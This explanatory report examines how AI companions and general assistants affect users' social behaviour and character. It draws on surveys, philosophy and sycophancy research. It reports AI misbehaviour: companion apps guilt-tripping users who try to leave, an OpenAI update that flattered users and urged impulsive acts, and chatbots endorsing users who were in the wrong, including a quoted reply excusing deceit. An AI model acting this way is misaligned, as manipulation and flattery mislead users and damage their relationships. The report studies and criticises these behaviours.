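# How AI companionship affects users' social behaviour and character

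## What AI companions are and how they might change their users

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, confidant or partner. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, and Replika and Character.AI are among the best known. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) quotes the app-store entry for a smaller one, HiWaifu, which offers a "Friend, Romantic Partner, Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend". Many more people talk in the same way to general assistants such as ChatGPT. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have begun to ask how this affects the way users treat other people and the kind of people they become.

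Researchers disagree about whether to define AI companions by what they are built for or by how people use them. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reserves the term for systems that companies build for lasting emotional relationships. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, include any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. Linthicum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions*, a report on a Stanford workshop that the AI company Anthropic co-organised, call companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". The definition by use suits this report's question better, because if confiding in a chatbot changes a person, how its maker advertises it should matter little. Still, findings about chatbots built for companionship may not apply to general-purpose assistants, or vice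 versa. De Freitas reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship.

This report includes general assistants because most AI companionship happens with them. In *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), 74.9% of 467 British and American adults who use AI socially named a general assistant as their companion, while 19.7% named a dedicated app. Most of those who named a general assistant may not have been looking for a friend. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares the way these relationships develop to friendship at work. For example, someone might ask an assistant for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague who will receive it, and get a sympathetic answer. The next time, they bring up the colleague before asking for help.

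### How common the use is

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 4% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Three months later, a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center classed 27% of American adults online as "AI companion users" (*The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). It counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, most commonly entertainment. Only a fifth of this group, or about 5% of adults online, had turned to a chatbot when lonely, which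 is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

In Britain, too, more people have tried AI companionship than use it regularly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that 33% of 2,028 adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked about companion platforms such as Replika. In their sample, 20.2% had tried one, nearly a third of these only once or twice, and about 9% of the whole sample used one at least weekly. The first survey found much lower use of purpose-built companions, at just 5%, against 68% for general assistants. Enock and Margetts's figure may be higher because some respondents had ChatGPT in mind.

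Young people report more use. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

Companionship looks much less common when measured by messages. Relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and games or role-play another 0.4%, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. But 1.9% of 2.5 billion is over 47 million messages a day, and a person can have one important conversation a week among hundreds of practical requests. Companies' own totals are also hard to interpret. Replika reported more than 40 million users in 2025, a number that *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) repeats, whereas De Freitas gives 2.5 million. The larger figure may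 include every account ever opened. Probably around a tenth of adults in Britain, and perhaps fewer in the United States, use AI companions regularly, and a much larger group has tried them.

### Feelings, conduct and character

An AI companion might change how a person feels, especially how lonely they feel. It might also change how the person behaves with others, such as how much time they spend together, whom the person asks for advice, and whether they make up after a quarrel. Finally, it might change the person's character, meaning what they are inclined to do across many situations. This report covers behaviour and character, and discusses loneliness only where it helps to explain them.

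Loneliness, social behaviour and character can change independently of one another. A widower who chats with Replika every evening may feel less lonely and therefore stop going to his club. A student may see her friends as often as before but listen to them less patiently. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not, and the researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to the chatbot or the reverse. Knowing which came first would still not show how they treat their friends. Social satisfaction, which is how content people say they are with their dealings with other people, does not fit neatly under either loneliness or social behaviour, since it can fall while the hours spent with friends stay the same.

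Judging harm or benefit also requires a comparison. Knox and colleagues call a companion harmful if people end up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The two comparisons can give different results. A flattering companion may leave an isolated man better off than he would be with no companion, but worse off than he would be with a franker one.

### Four pathways

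The simplest way a companion could change its user's behaviour is through displacement, in which the user gives the chatbot time or confidences that would otherwise go to people. After a bad day at work, for example, a woman might tell ChatGPT about it instead of ringing her sister. Shi and colleagues argue that she loses more than time with her sister, because telling people one's troubles is one of the ways relationships form and deepen. De Freitas suggests that displacement could also happen less obviously, through guilt. An audit of five companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who stays out of guilt gives the app care that a parent or friend might have had. This is still a prediction, which De Freitas proposes to test by checking whether guilt and a sense of responsibility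 for the AI explain some of the displacement after accounting for the user's attachment to it.

A companion could also make users expect more of other people, even if they spend as much time with them as before. A man used to instant, attentive replies might start to find his wife's tired "mm-hm" cold, though her manner hasn't changed. One respondent in the Elon survey described AI as "endlessly patient and always polite", which few spouses are late at night. The effect depends on whether users hold people and AI to the same standard. Gallup's researchers warned that young people may expect different things of an AI companion and of a human friend. If so, a chatbot's patience need not make them less satisfied with people.

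AI companions may also deprive users of practice at getting on with others. In *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, Compton and Nagendran (2026) argue that people learn this skill from responses that vary with what they do, such as when a joke falls flat or a clumsy apology makes things worse. They don't learn it from approval that stays the same whatever they do. A teenager who gets praise for every draft apology, for example, never finds out which apologies work. Compton and Nagendran give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, bluntly and vaguely, that it did a poor job. An agreeable chatbot apologises and thanks the user. A better one would reply, roughly as a colleague would, that it cannot act on the criticism without knowing what went wrong. The paper is a perspective with a research agenda and reports no original data. It does not object to warmth as such,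 since praise for an apology that deserves it also teaches something.

In the hopeful pathway, a companion gives someone the confidence, or just the words, to approach other people. Another respondent in the Elon survey had asked a chatbot how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson. From the outside this can look the same as displacement, because in both cases a person is talking to a machine about a relationship. The difference is whether the person then talks to the grandson.

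### The secure base

De Freitas draws on attachment theory to explain how such a benefit could arise. Psychologists first developed the theory to describe the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later extended it to adults. An attachment has four features. People try to stay close to the attachment figure and suffer when they lose it. They turn to it for comfort in distress, which makes it a safe haven. It also gives them the security to explore and act on their own, which makes it a secure base. For example, a toddler may wander further across a playground because a parent is sitting on the bench.

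De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four marks. The secure base matters most for how users deal with other people, because comfort alone might just as easily keep them at home. Evidence that companions provide a secure base is limited. In one six-week study, college students who used a wellness-oriented companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without the app. In another, users who anthropomorphised the companion more, attributing human traits such as feelings to it, reported larger effects on their dealings with people. Teenagers also say that they practise conversation with companions.

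De Freitas calls the evidence for this mark the most tentative of the four, because the studies show some spillover into the rest of life but rarely compare it with the effects of other kinds of support. The students without the app got nothing in its place, so a weekly coffee group might have done as much or more. Feeling connected to a university also doesn't show that students treated anyone differently. De Freitas's own material also describes apps that plead with users when they say goodbye. Such apps are badly suited to being a secure base, which a person must be able to leave.

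### Where sycophancy comes from

A companion that flatters would make lost practice worse, and probably the raised standard too. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's views and actions whether or not they deserve it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the computer scientists Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the word more narrowly and measure only agreement with false beliefs, though they note that others include emotional validation and uncritical moral endorsement. The broader sense matters more for companionship because the user's claim is usually that a friend behaved badly.

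A chatbot can learn to flatter without being designed to. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then commonly refine it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters choose the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score, called the reward. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers that score well. Compton and Nagendran point out that raters judge whether an answer seems helpful, polite or empathetic, and have no particular reason to consider how the advice would turn out. An answer that takes the user's side does well by these criteria.

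Shapira and colleagues work out how a slight leaning among raters becomes a strong one in the chatbot. In the usual model of such comparisons, the gap in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Training then reweights the answers the chatbot would have given anyway:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k × reward)

Here k measures how strongly the training shifts the chatbot towards answers that raters prefer. In an invented example, raters prefer an agreeable answer to a frank one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the chatbot gives each answer half the time before this training. With k = 1, the trained chatbot gives the agreeable answer 60% of the time. With k = 5, the odds become 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6 to 1, so it gives the agreeable answer 88% of the time.

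Training amplifies the raters' existing bias toward agreement. It changes little when the chatbot is already almost certain to give the same answer whatever the user thinks, as with a simple sum. Advice about a quarrel rarely has such a fixed answer, so training can probably amplify the bias considerably in companionship. Shapira and colleagues also derive a corrective penalty on agreement that developers can subtract from the reward, so sycophancy is not a fixed property of chatbots.

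Training a model on users' approval can have the same effect as training it on raters' approval. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Willison (2025) highlights the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened its main reward signal.

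Flattery differs from submission. A submissive companion makes no demands and goes along with whatever the user wants, and it may do so without complimenting them. An app that begs its user to stay does make demands, even if they are only simulated.

### Character as habit

Arguments about character usually borrow their terms from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. In this tradition, a virtue is a settled disposition to feel, judge and act well, and a vice is a settled disposition to do so badly. A patient person, for example, reliably sits through a friend's long stories, for good reasons and without seething. Someone who sits through them while seething has self-control, which Aristotle ranks below virtue.

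People acquire these dispositions through practice, a process called habituation, rather than being born with them. Aristotle compares this to learning a craft. People become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, and they become just by doing just acts. Bad practice likewise forms bad dispositions, as building badly makes bad builders.

The idea raises two worries about companions, which call for different evidence. One is moral deskilling, the loss of moral skills through lack of practice. A user never has to wait, compromise or admit a fault with a submissive companion, and so gets no practice in mutual regard, which means treating another person's needs and judgement as limits on one's own wishes and being treated the same way in return. But a user who gets that practice elsewhere may lose nothing. The other worry is carry-over, in which a habit formed with a machine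 shows up in dealings with people. That requires snapping at a chatbot and snapping at a person to exercise the same disposition, which they may not do if the user is quite sure that nobody is there. The habits Aristotle described also take years to form, so a month-long study can at best detect a change in behaviour that might later become a change in character.

### Reading the numbers

Studies of these questions often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to spend a month with or without a companion, then ask how willing they would be to apologise after a quarrel, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion group averages 4.7 and the other group 5.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference of 0.3 is 0.2 standard deviations, written as d = 0.2, which researchers conventionally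 call small. The two groups' scores overlap almost entirely. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person without a companion would be more willing to apologise about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

The other common figure, β, is a regression coefficient, also expressed in standard deviations. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, the standard deviation of weekly use was about 7.5 hours. If a β of −0.1 linked hours of use to the apology scale, someone with 7.5 more hours a week would score a tenth of a standard deviation lower, or 0.15 points, with the other measured factors equal. Unless hours were assigned at random, such a β does not show the direction of influence, because people who hate apologising may like chatbots more.

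Some researchers then run a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another occurs through a third. They might estimate how much of the drop in willingness to apologise occurs because users became more certain they were right. The experiment in the example randomly assigned the companion but not users' certainty, so this estimate requires assumptions that a simple comparison of the two groups does not.

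## The argument that flattering companions weaken honesty and patience

If people become honest and patient through practice, as Aristotle held, a companion that never calls for honesty or patience might leave its users with less of both. Philosophers and psychologists have put this worry in several ways, most of which fit one argument:

1. People acquire virtues such as honesty and patience by practising them, and keep them by going on practising.
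2. This practice takes someone else, who can be misled, who makes one wait and who sometimes objects.
3. A flattering, always available companion provides none of this.
4. Time with the companion replaces time with people, or changes how the user behaves with them.
5. Therefore the user's honesty and patience weaken.

The claims that virtues come from practice and that practising them requires another person are mostly conceptual. A man who has never had to wait for anything may be good-tempered, but it would be odd to call him patient. Similarly, telling the truth takes little honesty if nobody would believe the lie. The first claim also depends on psychology, since practice might not build lasting dispositions, but the philosophers in this debate largely take that part from Aristotle and everyday experience. The description of the companion is empirical, and it could become false if a company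 updated its software. Whether companions replace or reshape time with people is also empirical, and only evidence about users can settle it.

The conclusion also depends on how much practice a user loses. A mother of three with a difficult boss probably still gets plenty of practice at being patient. The argument applies best to people who have most of their close conversations with a companion, and to young people, who are still acquiring the virtues. It is a separate question whether someone who insults a companion or orders it about is practising a vice.

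### Telling a friend, then a companion

Suppose Ruth promises to help her friend Tom move flat on Saturday, but she is tired, so she stays in bed and texts him that she is ill. On Monday she rings to tell him the truth. Tom says his father carried the sofa instead and has hurt his back. "You could have just said," he tells her, and he doesn't answer her messages for two days.

Being honest on the call is hard for Ruth. Tom believed the text, so she could leave the lie uncorrected, or admit to being tired without admitting that she lied. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) that an honest person has learned whom to tell the truth, when, in what way and to what extent. Ruth has to judge all of this while Tom is talking. She also needs patience, first to hear about his father's back without interrupting to explain herself, and then to leave Tom alone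 until he is ready.

On Tuesday evening, Tom is still silent. Ruth tells a companion that she was too exhausted to help a friend move and that he is now ignoring her, but she doesn't mention the lie she texted him. Within seconds, the companion replies that she was right to listen to her body and that a good friend would understand. It has only her account, so she faces no consequences for leaving out the lie. She also hasn't had to wait for an answer or listen to a complaint.

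Real chatbots give similar replies. Stanford University (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave chatbots the case of a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. One model answered that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship apart from money.

Ruth had already told Tom, so the companion didn't replace that, but it may still change what she does next. If she now takes his silence as proof that he is a bad friend, she may not apologise again. If she had asked the companion before ringing, she might never have rung.

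A franker companion might have asked whether Tom knew the real reason. Answering would have required some honesty, but the question would still have come within seconds. Flattery mainly affects honesty and constant availability mainly affects patience, so a company could fix one problem without fixing the other.

### The flatterer and the friend

The *Nicomachean Ethics* describes people who praise everything and oppose nothing so as to give no pain, and calls them flatterers if they do it for gain. Aristotle says that a friend seeks our good while a flatterer seeks our pleasure, and that good friends become better by correcting each other. A commercial AI companion fits his description of the flatterer fairly well, except that the gain goes to the company.

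In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) follow Aristotle in treating the flatterer as a counterfeit friend, but their main objection to AI friendship would apply even to a companion that never flattered. They argue that being a friend means caring about someone's good for that person's own sake, which makes sense only if the other party has a good of its own. A camel has such a good because it does well when it lives a healthy camel's life, whether or not anyone rides it, while a car does well when it serves its driver's purposes. Lott and Hasselberger class chatbots with cars, including both the software and the character it presents. For example, a Replika persona that started swearing at its users would count as a faulty product.

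They then argue that the deepest friendships demand honesty, patience, forgiveness and courage for the friend's sake, and can strengthen these virtues over time. In their view, a "friend" that exists for the user's sake can't make such demands. When Ruth leaves Tom in peace for two days, she does it for him, but no amount of patience with the companion could do it any good. A franker companion would not help much, on this view, because it would still exist for the user's sake.

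Some defenders of friendship with machines accept that the affection is one-sided. Kate Darling, a roboticist, compares robots to pets, and the bioethicist Nancy Jecker calls the human side of such a bond "e-friendship". Lott and Hasselberger answer that a dog, unlike a robot, has a good of its own. A collector may keep a car in perfect condition because it is beautiful, but not for the car's sake.

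One of Lott and Hasselberger's own examples suggests a limit to their argument. They imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise responding with compassion. They use it to show that a chatbot can work perfectly while the character it presents is miserable. But if Lamentbot worked as intended, therapists would be training part of a virtue on something with no good of its own, much as pilots train in simulators where nobody can die. Lott and Hasselberger could reply that the therapists practise for the sake of future patients. That seems right, and it suggests that practice with a machine can count towards a virtue when the user intends to apply it with people.

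Another reply is that people flatter too. Friends take our side in quarrels, and a sister might well have told Ruth that Tom was overreacting. The best comparison so far suggests that chatbots flatter more than people do. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' existing views 49% more often than humans did. The models also endorsed 51% of the posters in a set of Reddit disputes where human readers had largely agreed that the poster was in the wrong. But those readers were strangers with no friendship to protect. Ruth's sister would probably be kinder, so the Reddit figure overstates the gap between a chatbot and a friend by an unknown amount.

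However, a chatbot's flattery may be harder to discount than a salesman's compliments, which most people learn to make allowances for. According to Stanford University, participants in the same research could not tell when a chatbot was being overly agreeable, perhaps because the models seldom wrote outright that users were right and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. Cody Turner, an ethicist, told Scientific American that users tend to see a computer as more objective than a person.

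### Moral deskilling

Vallor took the word "deskilling" from the study of work, where it describes changes such as machinists' skills losing their value when factories adopted automatic machine tools. *The Future of Military Virtue* extends the idea to soldiers, who might lose the ability to use force ethically if autonomous weapons take away their chances to practise doing so. Vallor later applied it to new media and social robots in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), and in a later passage, quoted in Comment's *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves*, warns of automated reasoning that "crowds out our own opportunities" to reason morally.

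A person can have moral skill without virtue. Aristotle required a virtuous person to know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm character. A con man may know how to break bad news gently without being virtuous. But Vallor argues that nobody can have the virtue without the skill. Someone who wants to be honest but has had no practice may blurt out the truth at a hospital bedside. If Vallor is right, losing moral skills would damage a person's character, but gaining them, from a chatbot or anywhere else, would not be enough to make it good.

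*Rituals and Machines* (2019), an article on Vallor's idea, identifies opportunities to practise and appropriate feedback as two things a learner needs. The need for feedback strengthens the argument, because it means a user could lose moral skill while seeing as many people as ever. Tom's silence was feedback on what Ruth had done, and the companion explained it away. If she took every quarrel to the companion afterwards, she would get plenty of practice but learn little from it.

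The loss might also affect people who never use a companion. In *Carebots and caregivers*, an earlier paper about robots that look after the old, the young and the sick, Vallor argued that caring for others has moral value for the carer. Listening to a friend's troubles is a small kind of care. If Ruth took all her troubles to a chatbot, Tom would get less practice at listening.

Charles Ess, who writes on ethics and digital technology, fears that the next generation may never acquire the virtues, which Ess calls "no-skilling". This seems more serious than losing them later. A girl of thirteen who confides in ChatGPT has had far less practice at quarrelling and apologising than a man of fifty who does the same, and if she misses that practice now, she may not know that anything is missing.

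Vallor is more cautious than some who cite the idea. For Vallor, whether a technology deskills people is "an empirical question" that depends on how they use it. In the 1920s, Vallor recalls, people worried that the telephone would isolate its users and undo their capacity for moral interaction. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. In the 2015 paper, Vallor accepts that technology could improve moral skills, but says that market and cultural forces were not pushing it that way. The telephone example is only partly reassuring about companions, because the person at the other end could object or hang up. Still, the example of the machinists alone doesn't show that companions deskill their users.

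### Is friction good for people?

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, bases the argument on social friction rather than on Aristotle. Social friction is the pushback, criticism and misunderstanding that arise because people are imperfectly attuned to one another. TechCentral.ie's *AI flattery undermining our ability to handle criticism, study finds* (2026) summarises her case: relationships deepen and moral understanding grows through such friction, and an AI that always agrees takes it away. Perry's *In defense of social friction* (2026) is a commentary in *Science* on *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments where flattering chatbots made people less willing to make amends. Perry worries most about young and isolated people, who could end up in an echo chamber.

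"It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," Perry told Scientific American. By this argument, distorted feedback leaves people knowing less about how to get on with others. Myra Cheng, who led the experiments, is also concerned that AI makes it very easy to avoid friction with other people.

But plenty of friction teaches nothing, or teaches the wrong thing. A boy whose father shouts at every mistake learns to hide his mistakes, and so practises dishonesty. A woman whose husband sulks for days may learn to give in. This objection does not defeat a narrower version of Perry's argument, close to Compton and Nagendran's, that people need responses that depend on what they have done, whether pleasant or not.

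The narrower form of the argument sets an easier standard for companions. They have to be accurate, which they can be without being difficult. A warm and accurate chatbot might even give someone better feedback than a cruel family does. Compton and Nagendran want researchers to measure how far a chatbot's responses distinguish good conduct from bad. Researchers would have to measure spouses and friends in the same way to know whether chatbots do worse.

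### Limited time

Even a companion that never flattered its users might make them impatient with other people by being constantly available. In *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts*, the philosophers Symons and Sanwoolu (2025) imagine a near future in which chatbots keep everyone from feeling lonely, public health improves and people prefer the chatbots to each other. They argue that something would still be missing, partly because chatbots aren't finite in the way people are. People have limited time, energy and attention, so an evening that Tom spends with Ruth is one he can't spend with anyone else, and giving that up is part of what makes his company meaningful. A chatbot can attend to any number of users at once without giving up anything for them.

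Symons and Sanwoolu compare the chatbot with a man who fakes love for his own ends. Unlike the chatbot, the man has to choose how to spend his evenings, and he could come to mean what he says. They also discuss the film *Her*, whose hero, Theodore, is shaken to learn that his AI companion is talking to thousands of other people while it talks to him.

This argument is about what relationships are worth, and on its own it implies nothing about users' virtues. Sanwoolu connects the two in a later article, Religion Unplugged's *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is*. If constant availability becomes the standard for a good companion, people may begin to expect it of one another. Sanwoolu already sees this in dating, where people usually read a slow reply as lack of interest when the other person may just be busy. Patience includes reading such delays fairly,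 as Ruth does if she takes Tom's silence as that of a hurt man with an injured father. The dating example is weak evidence about AI, though, because phones seem to have changed those expectations without AI companions.

Many users have little human company to lose. Symons and Sanwoolu concede that socially isolated people who can't get human company will probably be better off with artificial companions. In *AI is about to solve loneliness. That's a problem* (2025), Paul Bloom notes that roughly half of Americans over sixty say they feel lonely, depending on how the question is worded, and describes widows and widowers whose social circles slowly disappear. An eighty-five-year-old woman who has outlived her friends may spend an hour with Replika that she would otherwise have spent watching television. In that case she loses no practice with people, and she may keep up the habit of conversation.

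Lott and Hasselberger would still be concerned about her, because a companion does not need her care. They argue that giving one to a lonely person may undermine and disrespect the capacity to love and make sacrifices for others. This argument is much stronger if a care home buys the app and cancels its visiting scheme than if nobody would have visited anyway.

An isolated man of twenty-five is a harder case because he has no friends now but could make some. Symons and Sanwoolu suggest that a companion could keep him at home even if it is less rewarding than a friend, as long as it provides enough stimulation to reduce his urge to look for company. Studies that follow users over time are needed to show whether companions have this effect or instead give people like him the confidence to go out.

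### Hostile scaffolds

Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne combine several of these worries and add the company's interests. In philosophy of cognitive science, a scaffold is something in a person's surroundings that supports their thinking or action, such as a shopping list. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Spurrett and a co-author call a scaffold benign if it serves the user's interests. Hostile scaffolds rely on the same human abilities that benign ones do, but undermine or exploit the user while serving someone else. A slot machine might be an example, because its lights and near misses engage a gambler's ability to learn from signals, and the casino takes the money.

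Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne (2026), in *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, argue that chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) are hostile in this sense when used as friends. They expect users to become addictively dependent, risk losing social and moral skills, and lose motivation to deal with people. Losing motivation can lead to the same result as losing skills, because Ruth might still be able to apologise but no longer think it worth the trouble. The company, meanwhile, profits from the social difficulties that brought users to it.

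Calling a companion hostile gives a reason to expect its harm to last, though it doesn't make the harm any larger. A firm may gain customers if its companion leaves people less able to get on with each other, whereas a firm whose shoes hurt people's feet will lose them. Firms don't always follow this incentive: OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days. The label also assumes that companions damage their users' overall interests. If long trials found that users became better friends to other people, the firms would be profiting from helping their users, as a good piano teacher does. The case for calling companions hostile therefore depends on the evidence for deskilling.

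Users may not be able to solve the problem on their own. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, uses the term "capacity-hostile environments" for settings where AI hinders people from developing their abilities. *Rituals and Machines* likewise objects to making deskilling the individual's responsibility, because this overestimates how freely people choose their technology. Ruth can delete her app, but if her friends all take their troubles to chatbots, fewer of them will ring her or expect her to ring.

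### Helton's claim that the bond is bad in itself

In two guest posts on Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog in May 2026, the philosopher Grace Helton argues that some bonds with chatbots are bad in themselves, regardless of their effects. In the first post, *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, Helton argues that these bonds are not friendships. Friends must care about each other for the other's own sake, and this care must dispose them to look after each other. Helton argues that chatbots don't care about anyone and have no interests for a user to look after. A chatbot can work well or badly, but so can a swimming pool, which has no interests.

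The second post, *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (2026), is about what Helton calls pseudo-friendships, in which a person is emotionally bonded to a chatbot and tries to exercise the capacity for friendship with it. The attempt is bound to fail. Helton holds that this capacity is among the most valuable humans have, like the capacities for knowledge and bodily autonomy, and that thwarting a person's use of it is bad in itself. If someone keeps blocking your way along the pavement, that is bad even if you can walk freely everywhere else. Similarly, a sincere student of a pseudo-science fails to gain knowledge, even if the hobby does her good.

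No experiment on users could refute Helton's claim, because experiments measure what a relationship leads to and the claim is about what goes on within it. An opponent has to attack the reasoning instead. If thousands of people had companions for five years and ended up more honest, more patient and with more friends than a comparison group, Helton could accept those results and still hold the claim. Helton allows in the posts that a pseudo-friendship may be worth having overall, for instance because it relieves painful loneliness, and insists only that something about it is still bad.

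Two readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that a comedian who ties his own legs together thwarts his ability to walk, yet nothing bad has happened. Likewise, someone who knows that a chatbot is no friend, and wants only comfort, gets what she wanted. This reader suspected that any real damage comes from skills weakening through disuse, which is the lost-practice argument again. The objection is a good one against Helton's broader cases. Helton counts some of these knowing users as pseudo-friends because a person can experience a relationship as mutual while judging that it isn't, but it is doubtful that having this experience amounts to trying to make a friend.

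The other reader asked what justified assuming that chatbots have no interests, since they might have desires. Helton replied that the human visual system also learns and predicts in complex ways, yet we don't think it has desires. Evidence that chatbots do have interests would damage the argument, but it would have to come from research on chatbots rather than on their users.

Helton exempts people who use a chatbot for something other than friendship, such as a shy person practising social skills. So neither post's argument applies to a companion that works as a coach.

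### Companions that build virtue

If the problem is that companions never object, developers could build ones that do. Knox and colleagues compare companions with a better-designed companion, and by that standard much of the argument above is against bad design.

Philosophers were defending this possibility before today's chatbots existed. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), John Danaher argued that robots could plausibly be friends even by Aristotle's demanding standard, and that if they couldn't, they might still support friendships between people. The second claim is more useful here because it doesn't depend on whether a robot can be a friend. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues use the phrase "virtuous robotics" for designing robots that help people develop good character, which doesn't require the robots themselves to be virtuous.

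Compton and Nagendran offer a more detailed design for giving users varied feedback, which they call contingent. One model would write several possible replies. A second would predict each reply's social consequences, such as whether it would make someone defensive or help to repair a quarrel, and the system would choose a reply partly based on those predictions. Developers could train the second model on transcripts of two people talking and data on how each affected the other. Developers would also judge whole conversations, since a reply that pleases the user now may make things worse three turns later.

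One of the paper's sample replies praises an apology because "it names the impact without overexplaining". Another warns that a message may get the user what they want in the short term but leave the other person feeling pressured. If Ruth drafted a text that explained her tiredness at length, the companion might point out that it didn't mention Tom's father. Current models can do something like this. In a conversation from experiments by Cheng and colleagues, reproduced in The Decoder, a chatbot that didn't flatter the user said the user wasn't justified in excluding a sibling and pressed the user to consider the sibling's side.

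Even an agreeable companion may do some good. The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger says in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* (Justice Everywhere) that companions can encourage self-reflection. Ruth might admit her lie to a chatbot on Sunday night because nobody is there to be angry, and then find it easier to admit to Tom on Monday.

*Rituals and Machines* proposes a different design based on Confucian ethics, which would "ritualise" machines so that using them cultivates virtue. Confucian *li* are shared rituals and courtesies, from receiving guests to how one stands, that prescribe how people in different roles should treat each other. On this view, following a community's standards of outward conduct shapes inner character. Users might, for instance, have to greet a companion, or thank it before leaving. They might merely go through the motions, though Aristotle also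 thought that learners do the right acts before they fully have the virtue.

Compton and Nagendran name several risks in their own proposal. A contingent companion might criticise too much, or misjudge the manners of another culture. Users might also learn to satisfy the model without getting better with people. This last risk matters most for character. Ruth could become expert at apologies that the companion approves of without caring any more about Tom, and Aristotle's standard would not count that skill as a virtue.

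A user can also get rid of a companion that objects. Scientific American reports that in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the flattering chatbots even when they gave bad advice. Ruth can stop seeing Tom too, but she would lose a friend of ten years, whereas a new companion takes a few minutes to set up. Contingent companions may therefore work best where someone other than the user has a say, as in a school or a counselling course, or for people who want coaching enough to put up with objections.

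Patience is harder to design for. Symons and Sanwoolu consider giving an AI limited attention, so it could keep up only a few close relationships, or an "emotional energy" that runs down and has to recover. Even then, they argue, it could not take a full part in a close relationship, because it has to compress different values into a single score. A parent instead has to weigh love for one child against fairness to all. Ruth waits for Tom because he is hurt and has his father to look after, but she would wait for the companion because a company had set a timer. That might give her some practice at waiting, as queueing does, but it wouldn't teach her to see why someone else needs the time.

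## Does commanding or mistreating a companion damage character?

Users give their companions orders, rewrite their personalities and sometimes insult them, and some users worry about this. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, several posters wondered whether abusing a bot was morally wrong.

Suppose Daniel has an AI companion called Maya. He messages it at three in the morning without asking if it's a good time, and when it raises a subject that bores him, he tells it to stop, which it does. On bad evenings he calls it stupid and worthless, and he enjoys reading its apologies. If Maya feels nothing, as most experts believe of current chatbots, he isn't hurting it, so any objection has to be about Daniel himself or the people he deals with.

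### A partner that cannot refuse

If Daniel had a girlfriend, he would have to find out whether she was awake and willing to talk. Her yes would mean something because she could have said no. Maya is a submissive AI companion, so its agreement reflects only how the software works. Critics think that he misses practice at mutual regard and practises getting his own way instead.

*Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, by the philosophers Miyahara and Shimizu, quotes a warning of this kind about voice assistants from Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, who advocate "virtuous robotics". Cappuccio and colleagues think users always have the upper hand because an assistant never judges or questions them. They think this is likely to make people self-indulgent and spoil their empathy, and at worst to lead them to repeat the abuse with living creatures. Daniel's case looks worse than shouting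 at a kitchen speaker, since he has the conversations with Maya that other people have with a partner.

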